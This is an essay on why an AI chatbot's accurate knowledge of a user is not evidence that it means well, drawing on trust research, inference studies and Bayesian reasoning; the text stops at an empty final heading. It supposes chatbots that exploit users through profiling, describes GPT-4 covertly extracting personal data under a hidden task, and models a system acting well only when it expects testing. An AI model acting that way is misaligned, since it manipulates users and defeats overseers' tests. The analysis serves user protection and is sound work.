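# Mistaking an AI's accurate model of you for evidence that it is benevolent

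## What the mistake is

Many AI chatbots store information about their users and draw on it in later conversations. They can use it to describe a user's habits, guess what the user will want next, and sometimes name a worry the user has never put into words. What a system has stored or inferred about a person is its model of that person. People who receive an accurate description of themselves may mistakenly conclude that the system means well by them, but an accurate model of someone is as useful for exploiting them as for helping them.

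Suppose a woman has spent a year asking a chatbot about work, sleep and money. When she asks for help with a household budget, the chatbot adds that she tends to ask about money on days when she complains about her manager, and that she seems afraid of losing her flat. Both remarks are right, though she had not noticed the pattern and had told nobody about the fear. She decides that the chatbot is on her side, so when it recommends a loan a week later, she takes it without looking at others.

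Real users have published accounts that contain most of this story. In *The Machine That Saw Me*, Jonathan Robinson recalls asking ChatGPT about figure skating, and then about feats that people once thought impossible. ChatGPT pointed out that this theme recurred in his questions. When he asked for more, it described his blind spots, including a habit of assuming that people will accept something once they have seen the evidence. Robinson felt "exposed", but he recognised himself at once and told a colleague that their whole team needed to know about this blind spot. He never writes that ChatGPT wishes him well, and he didn't need to believe that, because he could check the description against his own memory. The woman with the loan goes further than Robinson by inferring that the AI wishes her well.

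### Competence, authority and goodwill

Accuracy can lead a person to conclude that a system is competent, that its judgment should be final, or that it wants what is good for them. Accuracy supports some of these conclusions better than others.

Competence has the best claim. If a chatbot's remarks about the woman turn out right month after month, then it is good at describing her. (Whether it is also good at comparing loans is another matter, and nothing in the description of her bears on it.)

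People give a source authority when they let it settle a question. Grant Blashki, a doctor in Melbourne, describes doing this in *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (2026). ChatGPT summarised his year from 909 conversations and picked out three themes: the AI software he makes for family doctors, his lectures and articles on planetary health, and creative hours spent with his family. He found the summary accurate, "uncomfortably so". It later bothered him that he had accepted it without question, like "a considered verdict", when it was a pattern extracted from his own chats.

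Belief in an AI's goodwill is harder to document, because people seldom state it outright. Tulane University's *It Knows Me* reports a focus group held after the university had given students free access to a platform with the same OpenAI models as ChatGPT. Many were still paying $20 a month for ChatGPT, and one explained the preference by saying that it "knows me". We can't tell from the remark alone whether the student meant only that ChatGPT saves some typing or also sensed some goodwill in it.

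Companies have encouraged people to take an assistant's knowledge of them as a sign of goodwill. Mustafa Suleyman's (2024) launch essay for Microsoft's Copilot, *An AI companion for everyone*, promised that the assistant would be "in your corner" and "always strongly aligned with your interests", and in the next sentence that it understands the context of your life. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces an upgrade to ChatGPT's memory, puts "knowing you, helping you, and doing more for you" in a single phrase. David Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, traces how this language developed. In February 2024, OpenAI was selling memory as a way to avoid repeating information. By the end of April 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were all describing assistants that get to know *you*. Gaertner observes that knowing you sounds like something a friend does. Marketing copy is poor evidence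 of what users believe, but this copy presents knowledge and loyalty together, as though one led to the other.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Research on trust has distinguished between these things for decades. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. In this model, trust depends on a person's general readiness to trust and on three beliefs about the other party.

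Ability covers the skills that give someone influence within a particular domain. It is limited to a domain because a firm may trust an analyst with technical work but not with phoning an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to "want to do good to the trustor, aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Someone who consistently pursues profit at all costs still lacks integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects that principle.

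Mayer and colleagues argue that ability, benevolence and integrity can each vary without the others, though the three may be related. In their example, a mentor who knows the profession, the company and its politics can help a younger colleague, but this knowledge shows only that help is possible. Suppose the younger colleague has made a mistake and wonders whether to admit it. A manager who is attached to the colleague may try to shield them. Another manager with the same knowledge, ability and principles, but no such attachment, may use the admission in whatever way serves the company best.

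An AI's accurate model of a person is a form of ability. The AI can use it to tailor either help or pressure to that person. TechRadar's *ChatGPT can remember more about you than ever before* says that AI tools in general fulfil their goals better the more they know about us, whatever those goals are.

People might still mistake accurate knowledge of them for goodwill because, in human relationships, the two are usually learned about together. Mayer and colleagues expect benevolence to matter more as a relationship goes on, because it takes repeated dealings to learn how someone is disposed towards you. Knowledge and evidence of goodwill therefore tend to build up over the same months. A friend who knows your habits has usually also had many chances to treat you badly, and you have seen how they acted. Software can have the knowledge without that history. Gaertner recounts that in March 2026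 Google released a tool that moves a user's stored memories from other assistants into Gemini. With one paste, Gemini receives knowledge gathered over months about someone it has never dealt with.

### How listeners check a speaker

The woman in the example has to decide how to treat what a source tells her, and this narrower problem has its own literature. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others. They describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. For example, people walk through a crowded street without fear partly because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else.

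Sperber and colleagues say a reliable informant must be competent, which means having genuine information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it. They think competence is the smaller worry. Other people are mistaken about as often as we are, but their interests rarely match ours exactly, and sometimes misleading us serves them best. Trust should therefore vary with the topic and the circumstances. In one of their examples, you can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one herself, even though her expertise is the same. Adjusting trust this finely takes effort, and they add that people commonly fall back on a general impression of how trustworthy someone is. People who rely on a general impression could let evidence of someone's competence affect their judgement of that person's motives.

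Their "benevolent" is a weaker requirement than benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' model. The speaker only has to intend to pass on genuine information. A chatbot could meet that standard with every sentence it produces about a loan and still steer the woman badly by choosing which true things to mention. The mistake here concerns the fuller sense, wanting what is good for her.

Listeners also check the content of a claim against what they already believe. When the claim is about the listener, the listener holds most of the relevant evidence. Robinson could recognise his blind spot without trusting ChatGPT. Sperber and colleagues note that some content is believable even from an untrustworthy source, and accepting such content doesn't commit the listener to any belief about the speaker. The trouble starts when the source goes on to make a claim the listener can't check. The woman knows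 whether she is afraid of losing her flat, but she is relying on the source to tell her whether the loan is a good one.

The same paper shows why knowing the listener helps a speaker get past these checks. Andy doubts that his friend Steve has a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he has one but expects Andy to disagree if she simply says so, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. She picks a fact that Andy will accept and lets him draw the conclusion. Barbara is honest, but the technique would work equally well for a dishonest speaker, and it works better the more accurately the speaker can predict what the listener already believes.

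### From an accurate model to deference

The path from a system's knowledge to a person's obedience has five links:

1. The system forms a model of the person.
2. Its output feels accurate to that person.
3. The person gives the system credit for the accuracy.
4. The system comes to seem kind.
5. The person defers to it.

Each of them can fail. First, the model may be wrong. *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You* (Ece Yildirim, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for bands similar to Nirvana. ChatGPT then stored a memory that the user liked Nirvana, which was a reasonable guess, but the user had never said so. Output can also feel accurate without a good model behind it. In the Barnum effect, people take a description that would fit nearly anyone as personal to them. Felt accuracy (how right a description seems to the person described) is separate from predictive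 accuracy (how often it is right by some outside standard).

Users may also reject what the system has inferred. Simon Willison (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin on an early memory feature for Microsoft's search engine Bing. The team first planned to let users see and edit their profiles, but hid the profiles after people objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". Parakhin's account doesn't establish whether the entries were false or merely unwelcome.

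People may also not credit the system for an accurate description. Robinson points out that everything in his came from things he had typed himself, and he compares the experience to passing a mirror. People can also give a system full credit for its insight without thinking it kind. Still, *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Aditya Gulati and Oliver, 2026) gives some reason to think that people may easily go from crediting a system to thinking it kind. Gulati and Oliver argue that people's trust in chatbots comes largely from conversational cues, such as fluency and apparent empathy, and often not from any demonstrated trustworthiness. They point to the halo effect, in which one good trait colours the judgement of others, and say that users may come to believe a chatbot "knows" or "cares". They propose thinking of chatbots as skilled salespeople whose objectives the deploying organisation sets.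 The comparison is especially apt because good salespeople make customers feel understood. Gulati and Oliver also assert that those objectives rarely match the well-being of users, but they offer no count to show how often this happens.

Accuracy may even make people suspicious. The Star's *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026) calls it "unsettling" to see what chatbots have figured out. In *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, Ben Werdmuller (2026) concludes from the profiles ChatGPT builds that it will be a poor steward of the power they give it. Accuracy alone does not justify his distrust, just as it does not justify trust. Unease does not always protect people, since Blashki and Robinson both felt uneasy but accepted the description anyway.

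People can also defer to an AI without believing it means them well. *Caveat usor* (2023), a paper on vigilance towards AI, distinguishes trust that requires the trusted party to have motives from trust as an unquestioning attitude, in which a person stops asking whether someone or something is doing its job. The paper allows that people can take this attitude towards AI systems. So if all we know is that the woman took the loan without checking, we can't say that she mistook accuracy for kindness. She may have thought the chatbot was good at loans, which is a different error and needs a different remedy.

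### What benevolence can mean for an AI system

*Keep Trusting* reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, considers "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model of trust gives his view some support, since they meant it for parties who seem to act with volition. If benevolence requires felt concern for another person, nobody currently knows how to establish that a chatbot is benevolent, and many would deny that it could be.

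Survey research avoids the problem by asking how a system appears. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), which develops a questionnaire to measure such trust, treats a system as benevolent if it appears oriented towards users' interests and well-being. This suits a study of what people believe, but it can't show whether the belief is correct, because a system that only appeared benevolent would get the highest score.

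A working definition based on conduct is that an AI system is benevolent towards a user if it has a stable tendency to act for that user's good, even when this conflicts with what its training rewarded or with what earns money for the company that runs it. The tendency must hold across topics and over time, including when nobody is checking. The user's good differs from the user's momentary wishes and from the feeling of being understood. People disagree about what is good for a person, and the definition does not settle that, though few would call it good to take on a loan one cannot repay.

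The clause about conflict matters most. It serves the same purpose as "aside from an egocentric profit motive" in Mayer and colleagues' definition. When the best loan for the woman is also the one that pays the company most, a benevolent system and a purely commercial one will recommend the same loan, and knowing her well will help both do so. Their recommendations will differ only when her interests conflict with the company's. Training can create a similar conflict even at a company with good intentions. If developers want a system to help people and therefore reward replies that users rate highly, the revealing cases are those in which the user will dislike the helpful reply.

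It also matters whose goodwill is in question. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes competence trust, which concerns an assistant's skills, from alignment trust, which concerns whether the assistant or its developers have the right motives. A later paper, *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024), also makes justified trust depend on both competence and alignment. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) argues that trust in AI is possible only if the people who design, deploy and govern it act with integrity. The definition above concerns the system's own conduct, but a company's motives still matter because they help determine where the conflicts will arise and how the system will act in them.

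OpenAI began introducing advertisements into ChatGPT in February 2026. According to Yildirim, it can personalise them using past conversations and memories for users who have that setting switched on. OpenAI says that advertisers cannot see the conversations and that advertisements do not influence the chatbot's answers. If so, a user's fear of losing her flat might shape both the budget advice she gets and the advertisement beside it, without the advertisement affecting the advice. However accurately the chatbot described her, she could not confirm from this that its advice was unaffected. She would need to know what it recommends when the advertiser's loan is the worse option, and ordinary users rarely see that comparison.

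## How AI systems build a model of a person

Software builds models of people in three main ways. A recommender system fits numbers to a person's past choices, a language model infers things about the person from what they write, and a chatbot with memory keeps notes from one conversation to the next. A single product can do all three.

### Learning from past choices

Recommender systems choose which films, songs or products to show someone. Some rely on descriptions of the items. Pandora, an internet radio service, used trained analysts to score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. Collaborative filtering instead uses only a record of who liked what. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explains matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that did very well in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film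 ratings.

The record is a large table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Most cells are empty because each person has rated only a small share of the films. To fill them, matrix factorisation gives every user and film a short list of numbers, called a vector. Each number in a film's vector measures how much of some quality the film has, and the matching number in a user's vector measures how much that user likes the quality. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results.

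Koren and colleagues illustrate this with two qualities, whether a film is aimed at men or women and whether it is escapist or serious. Their imaginary user Gus should love *Dumb and Dumber*, hate *The Color Purple* and rate *Braveheart* about average. Suppose the first number runs from −1 (aimed at women) to +1 (aimed at men), the second runs from −1 (serious) to +1 (escapist), and Gus's vector is (1, 1). With some invented vectors for the films, the sums look like this:

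| Film | Film's vector | Calculation for Gus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dumb and Dumber* | (0.8, 1.0) | 1 × 0.8 + 1 × 1.0 | +1.8 |
| *Braveheart* | (1.0, −0.9) | 1 × 1.0 + 1 × −0.9 | +0.1 |
| *The Color Purple* | (−0.9, −0.8) | 1 × −0.9 + 1 × −0.8 | −1.7 |

The result is the predicted difference, in stars, between Gus's rating and the film's average. If *Dumb and Dumber* averages 3 stars, the system predicts that Gus will give it 4.8.

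The system finds the vectors by trial and error. If Gus actually gives the film 4 stars, the prediction was 0.8 too high, and the software shifts his numbers slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. With a step size of 0.1, his vector moves from (1, 1) to about (0.94, 0.92), and the prediction falls from 4.8 to about 4.7. (The film's vector would shift too, which this example leaves out.) The software goes through all the known ratings in this way, many times over, trying to make one total as small as possible:

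Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ × (squared lengths of the vectors)

The second term penalises large numbers, which keeps the system from fitting quirks in the old ratings that won't recur in new ones. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Real systems typically use 20 to 100 factors instead of two, and they also adjust for how popular a film is and how harshly a person rates. In another of Koren and colleagues' examples, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe tends to rate films 0.3 lower than other people do. Before accounting for Joe's tastes, the system would predict that he gives *Titanic* 3.9 stars.

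No one has to specify what the factors mean. Koren and colleagues examined the two most important factors in the Netflix data. One ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious films with strong female leads, and the other ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. Other factors may have no meaning that a person could name.

The total above measures only how well the system predicts ratings, not whether watching the film was good for Gus. Many services don't have ratings, so they use purchases, browsing history or viewing time. A system that learns from viewing time will model what Gus keeps watching, which may not be what he would choose on reflection.

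Similar mathematics can reveal personal characteristics that have little to do with taste in films. *Matrix Factorization Techniques* notes that the method is closely related to singular value decomposition, an older way of compressing a table. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* recounts how Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the older method to compress a table of 55,000 Facebook Likes into 100 components, then predicted users' characteristics from those components. According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, the study covered over 58,000 users and predicted sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes correctly in more than 80% of cases.

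### Inference from text

What people write to a chatbot can reveal more than they intend. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who complains online about an intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 correctly inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

Their method required no special training. The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They pasted each person's comments into a prompt and asked nine language models for their three best guesses at attributes such as age, income and place of birth. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was right 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy was about 98% for sex, 86% for location, 78% for age, 68% for education and 63% for income. After a commercial tool had deleted every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still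 got the location right about 55% of the time.

The researchers did not know the true answers, however, so they read the profiles and wrote down what they thought each person's attributes were, sometimes with the help of a search engine. They then tested the models only on labels they felt quite certain about. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about people who had left usable clues, rather than how often it would be right about a random person.

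A language model can also form a picture of its user without being asked to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such a picture inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot model from Meta. They used chatbots to generate thousands of conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the model's activations at that point. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, to tell one kind of user from another. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

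To test whether this information affects what the chatbot writes, Chen and colleagues altered the activations while it was answering, pushing them towards one kind of user or another. They did this for 30 questions per attribute and asked GPT-4 to judge which answer suited which user. With the more effective of two sets of probes, GPT-4 matched the answers correctly in 93% to 100% of cases. Some of the changes were worrying. For example, when asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers pushed the activations towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

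Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displayed these readings during a conversation, and 19 people tried it. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education matched what the participants reported about themselves 78% of the time. That is well below the scores on synthetic conversations, and it may not hold for other groups, since most of the participants were students or researchers. The readings were less accurate for women than for men (59% against 70%, averaged over all turns). One man found that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses because its model of him had the wrong gender.

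### Notes kept between conversations

Researchers have published prompts that turn conversations into notes about the user. These prompts show how a chatbot can build a profile, though commercial chatbots may work differently.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes one such prompt, which has a language model read a conversation and list the user's habits, goals, background and so on. The model gives each entry a reason and a confidence score between 0 and 1: at least 0.9 for something the user stated outright, 0.3 to 0.59 for a weak hint, and as low as 0.1 for a "very speculative but plausible" guess. Entries should describe something stable about the user, not a passing remark. The model must also list as many entries as possible, so the list will probably mix solid facts with weak guesses.

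For the woman from the first section, this prompt might produce a score of 0.95 for the entry that she dislikes her manager, because she has complained about her manager repeatedly, and 0.5 for the entry that she is afraid of losing her flat. If the software then stores the entries without their scores, the guess about her flat will look as certain as the entry about her manager.

Other prompts extract only what a particular use requires. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applies one to all the messages a user has ever sent, keeping anything that might bear on their mental or physical health. The prompt gives finances as an example, so a question about a household budget could end up in a health profile. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) studies AI agents that keep summaries of earlier sessions. Every five sessions, the researchers paste all the summaries into a new prompt and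 ask a language model to infer 24 attributes of the user. The model sees only the summaries, not the original conversations, and may answer "undetermined" if they contain no relevant information.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes memory from inference, which goes beyond what users explicitly state. A stored profile can make the two hard to tell apart. For example, ChatGPT inferred that a user liked Nirvana and saved the inference as if it were a memory.

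### Accuracy on personality

The best-known comparison of computers and people as judges of personality is Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell's *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). They used Facebook Likes to predict how 86,220 volunteers had scored on a 100-item personality questionnaire. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* reuses these predictions and describes the method as LASSO regression with ten-fold cross-validation. LASSO drops the Likes that add little to the prediction. For the cross-validation, the researchers split the volunteers into ten groups and predicted each group's scores from a formula fitted to the other nine. For comparison, friends and relatives filled in a 10-item questionnaire about the volunteers. According to Live Science's *Are Computers Better Judges of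 Personality Than Friends?*, about 17,600 volunteers had one such judge and about 14,400 had two.

The computer's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, against 0.49 for the judgements of Facebook friends. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) Stanford News (2015) reports that the computer needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227. The researchers concluded that AI "has a potential to know us better than our closest companions do".

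A correlation of 0.56 still leaves plenty of room for error. The predictions and the scores share about 31% of their variation (0.56 squared), compared with 24% for friends. If the scores follow a bell curve, a judge with a correlation of 0.56 will correctly pick the more extraverted of two random volunteers about 69% of the time. At 0.49, the correlation for friends, the figure is about 66%, and a coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

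The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the friends. The researchers fitted the computer's formula to people's descriptions of themselves, then scored both the computer and the friends on how well they matched such descriptions. A friend who saw through someone's flattering view of themselves would have lost points. But this can't fully explain the result, because the computer's judgements were also better than the friends' at predicting outcomes such as substance use and physical health. For some outcomes, they were more accurate than the volunteers' own ratings.

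Language models have done worse at judging personality from text. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu and Jin (2025) tested three models on 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences. The interviewees also completed a short personality questionnaire, and the best correlation between a model's ratings and the questionnaire scores was 0.27. The models gave consistent answers when the researchers repeated the test, but they tended to rate everyone moderate to high on each trait. Giving them more of the interview didn't make their trait ratings more accurate. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier studies with correlations between about 0.25 and 0.40. One of those studies found that the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. If that holds more generally, the confidence scores in a stored profile may be a poor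 guide too.

The gap may be partly because the Likes formula was fitted to data from tens of thousands of people with known scores, while the language models in Zhu and Jin's study had no such examples.

A model can also score highly at detecting personality because writers have already named theirs in the text. *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes work by Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez on posts from an online personality forum. Their models seemed very good at detecting each writer's Myers-Briggs type, a popular but scientifically doubtful way of sorting people into 16 personalities. But many writers had mentioned their type in their posts, and performance fell sharply when the researchers masked these mentions. On a different set of texts, essays, the models were moderately accurate and relied on words that made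 more psychological sense, such as "family" and "home" for agreeableness.

Real chat logs are the closest match to what a chatbot receives. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) compares what a language model can infer from the ChatGPT logs of 212 Indian users with what it can infer from their Google and YouTube histories. It scores the guesses with weighted F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and reaches 1 when every guess is right. ChatGPT logs gave the best results for education (0.78), age bracket (0.54) and voting preference (0.52). Search histories were better for gender (0.90 from Google), religion (0.83 from YouTube) and income (0.62 from Google). A system with a year of someone's conversations may therefore be able to infer their education much more reliably than their age.

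### Accuracy on how people will answer

Knowing facts about someone is different from predicting what they will think or do. To test how well a language model predicts, researchers give it a detailed record of one person and have it answer new questions as that person would. Such a simulation is often called a digital twin.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and behavioural experiments. The version revised in November 2026 compares simulations built from different kinds of information, using questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Simulations given only demographic facts gave the same answer as the real person 60.4% of the time. This rose to 69.4% with the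 interview, and to 72.8% with both interview and survey answers. A model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%.

These figures look better when compared with the participants' own consistency, since only 79.5% of their answers matched when they answered the same questions again two weeks later. The interview and survey together therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between guesses based on demographics and the person's own repeat answers. They also improved predictions of personality, but not of economic choices with real money at stake, and the simulated people remained more rational than the real ones.

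Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They based each twin on a person's answers to more than 500 questions, on topics including personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, many with unfamiliar material, and compared their responses with the twins' on 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If someone chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.833. They also measured how well the twins' answers reflected differences between people, using the correlation between the twins' and people's answers on each outcome.

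| What the predictions were based on | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins were 75% accurate, but a language model with no information about the person got 73%. The 500 answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than the 14 demographic facts did. The answers did help the twins tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 would put two random people in the right order only about 56% of the time. The twins' answers also varied too little, and on average they were closer to the generic model's answers than to those of the people they were supposed to imitate. Even the twins' group averages were only about as precise as a survey of ten real people.

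Predictions can correlate better with people's answers without being more accurate. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins based on the full record might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off in both cases, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

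Some of the difference between the two projects probably comes from the questions. Park and colleagues mostly report attitudes from a well-known survey, whereas Peng and colleagues included new experiments that could not have been in any language model's training data. Peng and colleagues also point out that Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation partly because they calculated it across questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure just by agreeing with the statements most people agree with.

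Better language models may not solve this. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the older GPT-4.1 gave the best results overall. Stronger models have come out since, but 500 answers may not contain enough information about how someone will react to something new.

AI systems are better at inferring facts that leave traces in what people write, such as where they live, than at predicting how a particular person will respond to an unfamiliar situation. A chatbot could correctly identify a woman's fear of losing her flat and still be bad at predicting how she would cope with a monthly loan payment. *Better than they know themselves?* (Razinsky, 2023) argues that even where algorithms outperform people's knowledge of themselves, the knowledge they have is different in kind from self-understanding.

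### One model, different objectives

None of these techniques determines what a company will use the model for. Suppose a film service predicts that Gus will give one film 4.7 stars and another 4.2. The service earns 10 cents if he watches the first and 50 cents if he watches the second. It will show him the first if it ranks films by predicted rating, but the second if it ranks them by predicted rating multiplied by earnings. Gus's vector and the accuracy of the predictions are the same either way.

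Staab and colleagues showed something similar with chatbots. They gave GPT-4 the public task of being an engaging conversation partner and the hidden task of finding out where the user lived, their age and their sex. For ethical reasons, GPT-4 also simulated the users, with instructions not to reveal this information. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59% of the time. The same ability would let an honest travel assistant suggest trains from the right city without asking.

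The objective partly shapes what a system learns about people. A recommender that learns from viewing time will learn what keeps Gus watching, but may never learn what he regrets watching. But a model built for one purpose often works for another. People clicked Like on Facebook pages for their own reasons, but researchers could use those clicks to predict the users' politics.

Changing what a stored memory is used for can be as easy as changing a sentence in the prompt. The software could insert the same note about the woman's flat next to an instruction to find her the cheapest loan or one to sell her the company's own.

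## What accuracy shows about intentions

An AI can use an accurate model of a person to help them or to exploit them. Accuracy could still be evidence of the AI's intentions, just as a positive medical test is evidence of illness even though some healthy people test positive. Probability theory offers a way to work out how strong that evidence is.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) includes a version that uses odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 70% is the same as odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33. The rule is then a single multiplication:

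odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The encyclopedia's example is whether a random American alive at the start of 2000 died that year. About 57% of those who died were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who lived. The ratio is about 10, so learning that the person was at least 75 multiplies the odds that they died by about ten, and the probability rises from 0.9% to 8.2%. A ratio below 1 would lower the odds, and a ratio of exactly 1 would leave them unchanged.

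For the woman with the loan, the hypothesis is that her chatbot is benevolent, and the evidence is that it described her accurately. Nobody has measured the probabilities, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose a user is 70% confident that her chatbot is benevolent, as if she had picked it at random from 100 chatbots, 70 of which are benevolent. If 90% of the benevolent chatbots describe their users accurately, and so do 90% of the others, then 63 benevolent chatbots and 27 others will give accurate descriptions. Since 63 is 70% of those 90, an accurate description should leave her confidence at 70%.

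A chatbot that cared about her would probably know her well, as hers does, and one that didn't care would be just as likely to. It's easy to miss this by considering only benevolent chatbots. The table shows what happens to her 70% under different assumptions.

| What she observes | Probability if benevolent | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
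| Accuracy, equally common in both kinds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 70% |
| Accuracy, more common in benevolent systems | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 78% |
| Accuracy, more common in the others | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 61% |
| An act for her good that costs the system something | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 95% |
| The same act, when a bad system would usually expect a test | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 73% |

Accuracy would be more common in benevolent systems if many of the others were careless products that nobody had tried to make good at understanding their users, and less common if companies that profit from steering people invested more in profiling them. The ratio could also fall below 1 because of tact, since a benevolent chatbot might guess that the woman is afraid of losing her flat and decide not to mention it.

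A chatbot that is not benevolent may be careless or exploitative, and an accurate description can raise the chance of exploitation even when it also raises the chance of benevolence. Suppose that 20 of the 30 other chatbots are careless and describe their users accurately 45% of the time, while 10 are exploitative and do so 90% of the time. Together they average 60%, as in the table's second row. After an accurate description, the chance that the woman's chatbot is benevolent rises from 70% to 78%. The chance that it is exploitative also rises, from 10% to 11%, because accuracy makes carelessness less likely.

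If each accurate remark has a likelihood ratio of 1, a hundred of them over a year would still leave her estimate at 70%, though they may feel like much stronger evidence than one. Even with a ratio of 1.5, she can't multiply by 1.5 for each new remark, because they all draw on the same stored model of her. Once a chatbot has shown that it knows her, she should expect more accurate remarks whether or not it is benevolent.

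The woman's starting estimate of 70% doesn't come from Bayes' rule, but she might have good grounds for it, such as independent tests of the chatbot or the company's conduct towards other customers. A friend of hers might start at 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people with different starting points can still agree on how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence. If the woman and her friend agree that the chatbot is equally likely to describe her accurately whether or not it is benevolent, its accuracy shouldn't change either estimate, though she may be right to trust it for other reasons.

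### Acting at a cost

Her confidence should change much more if the chatbot tells her that its own company's loan is a bad deal and sends her to a cheaper competitor. In the table, 80% of benevolent systems would do this but only 10% of the others, so her confidence should rise from 70% to 95%. Her friend's should rise from 20% to 67%.

Biologists and psychologists have described something similar in animals and people. *It's the Attention That Counts* (Ohtsubo, Matsumura and colleagues, 2014) reviews the idea of bond testing, in which one partner puts the other under stress to see whether they will stand by the relationship when it is to their own disadvantage. White-headed capuchin monkeys in Costa Rica, for instance, poke each other's eyes, a dangerous and apparently useless habit that one researcher has interpreted as a bond test.

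An act against a system's own interests is weaker evidence of benevolence if a bad system has reason to think someone is checking. Suppose an exploitative chatbot would recommend the competitor's loan 80% of the time when it expects a test, and 10% of the time otherwise. If it expects a test in six cases out of seven, it will recommend the competitor's loan 70% of the time overall. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 1.14, and the woman ends up 73% confident that the chatbot is benevolent, instead of 95%. Overseers who test AI systems face the same problem. It gets worse when the system knows the tester well, because a chatbot that has learned that she compares prices for insurance but never for loans can be honest about insurance and still exploit her on loans.

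She also has to know what would count as a real loss for the company. A company might willingly lose one loan if this made her more likely to take its mortgage later. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a patient player who deals with a series of short-term partners and announces an intended action to each. An honest player always does what it announced, but an opportunistic player can do something else. Under some conditions, the patient player can secure a high payoff by building a reputation for honesty. An opportunistic player may therefore keep its word for a long time just to benefit from that reputation.

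### Why accuracy can mean goodwill among people

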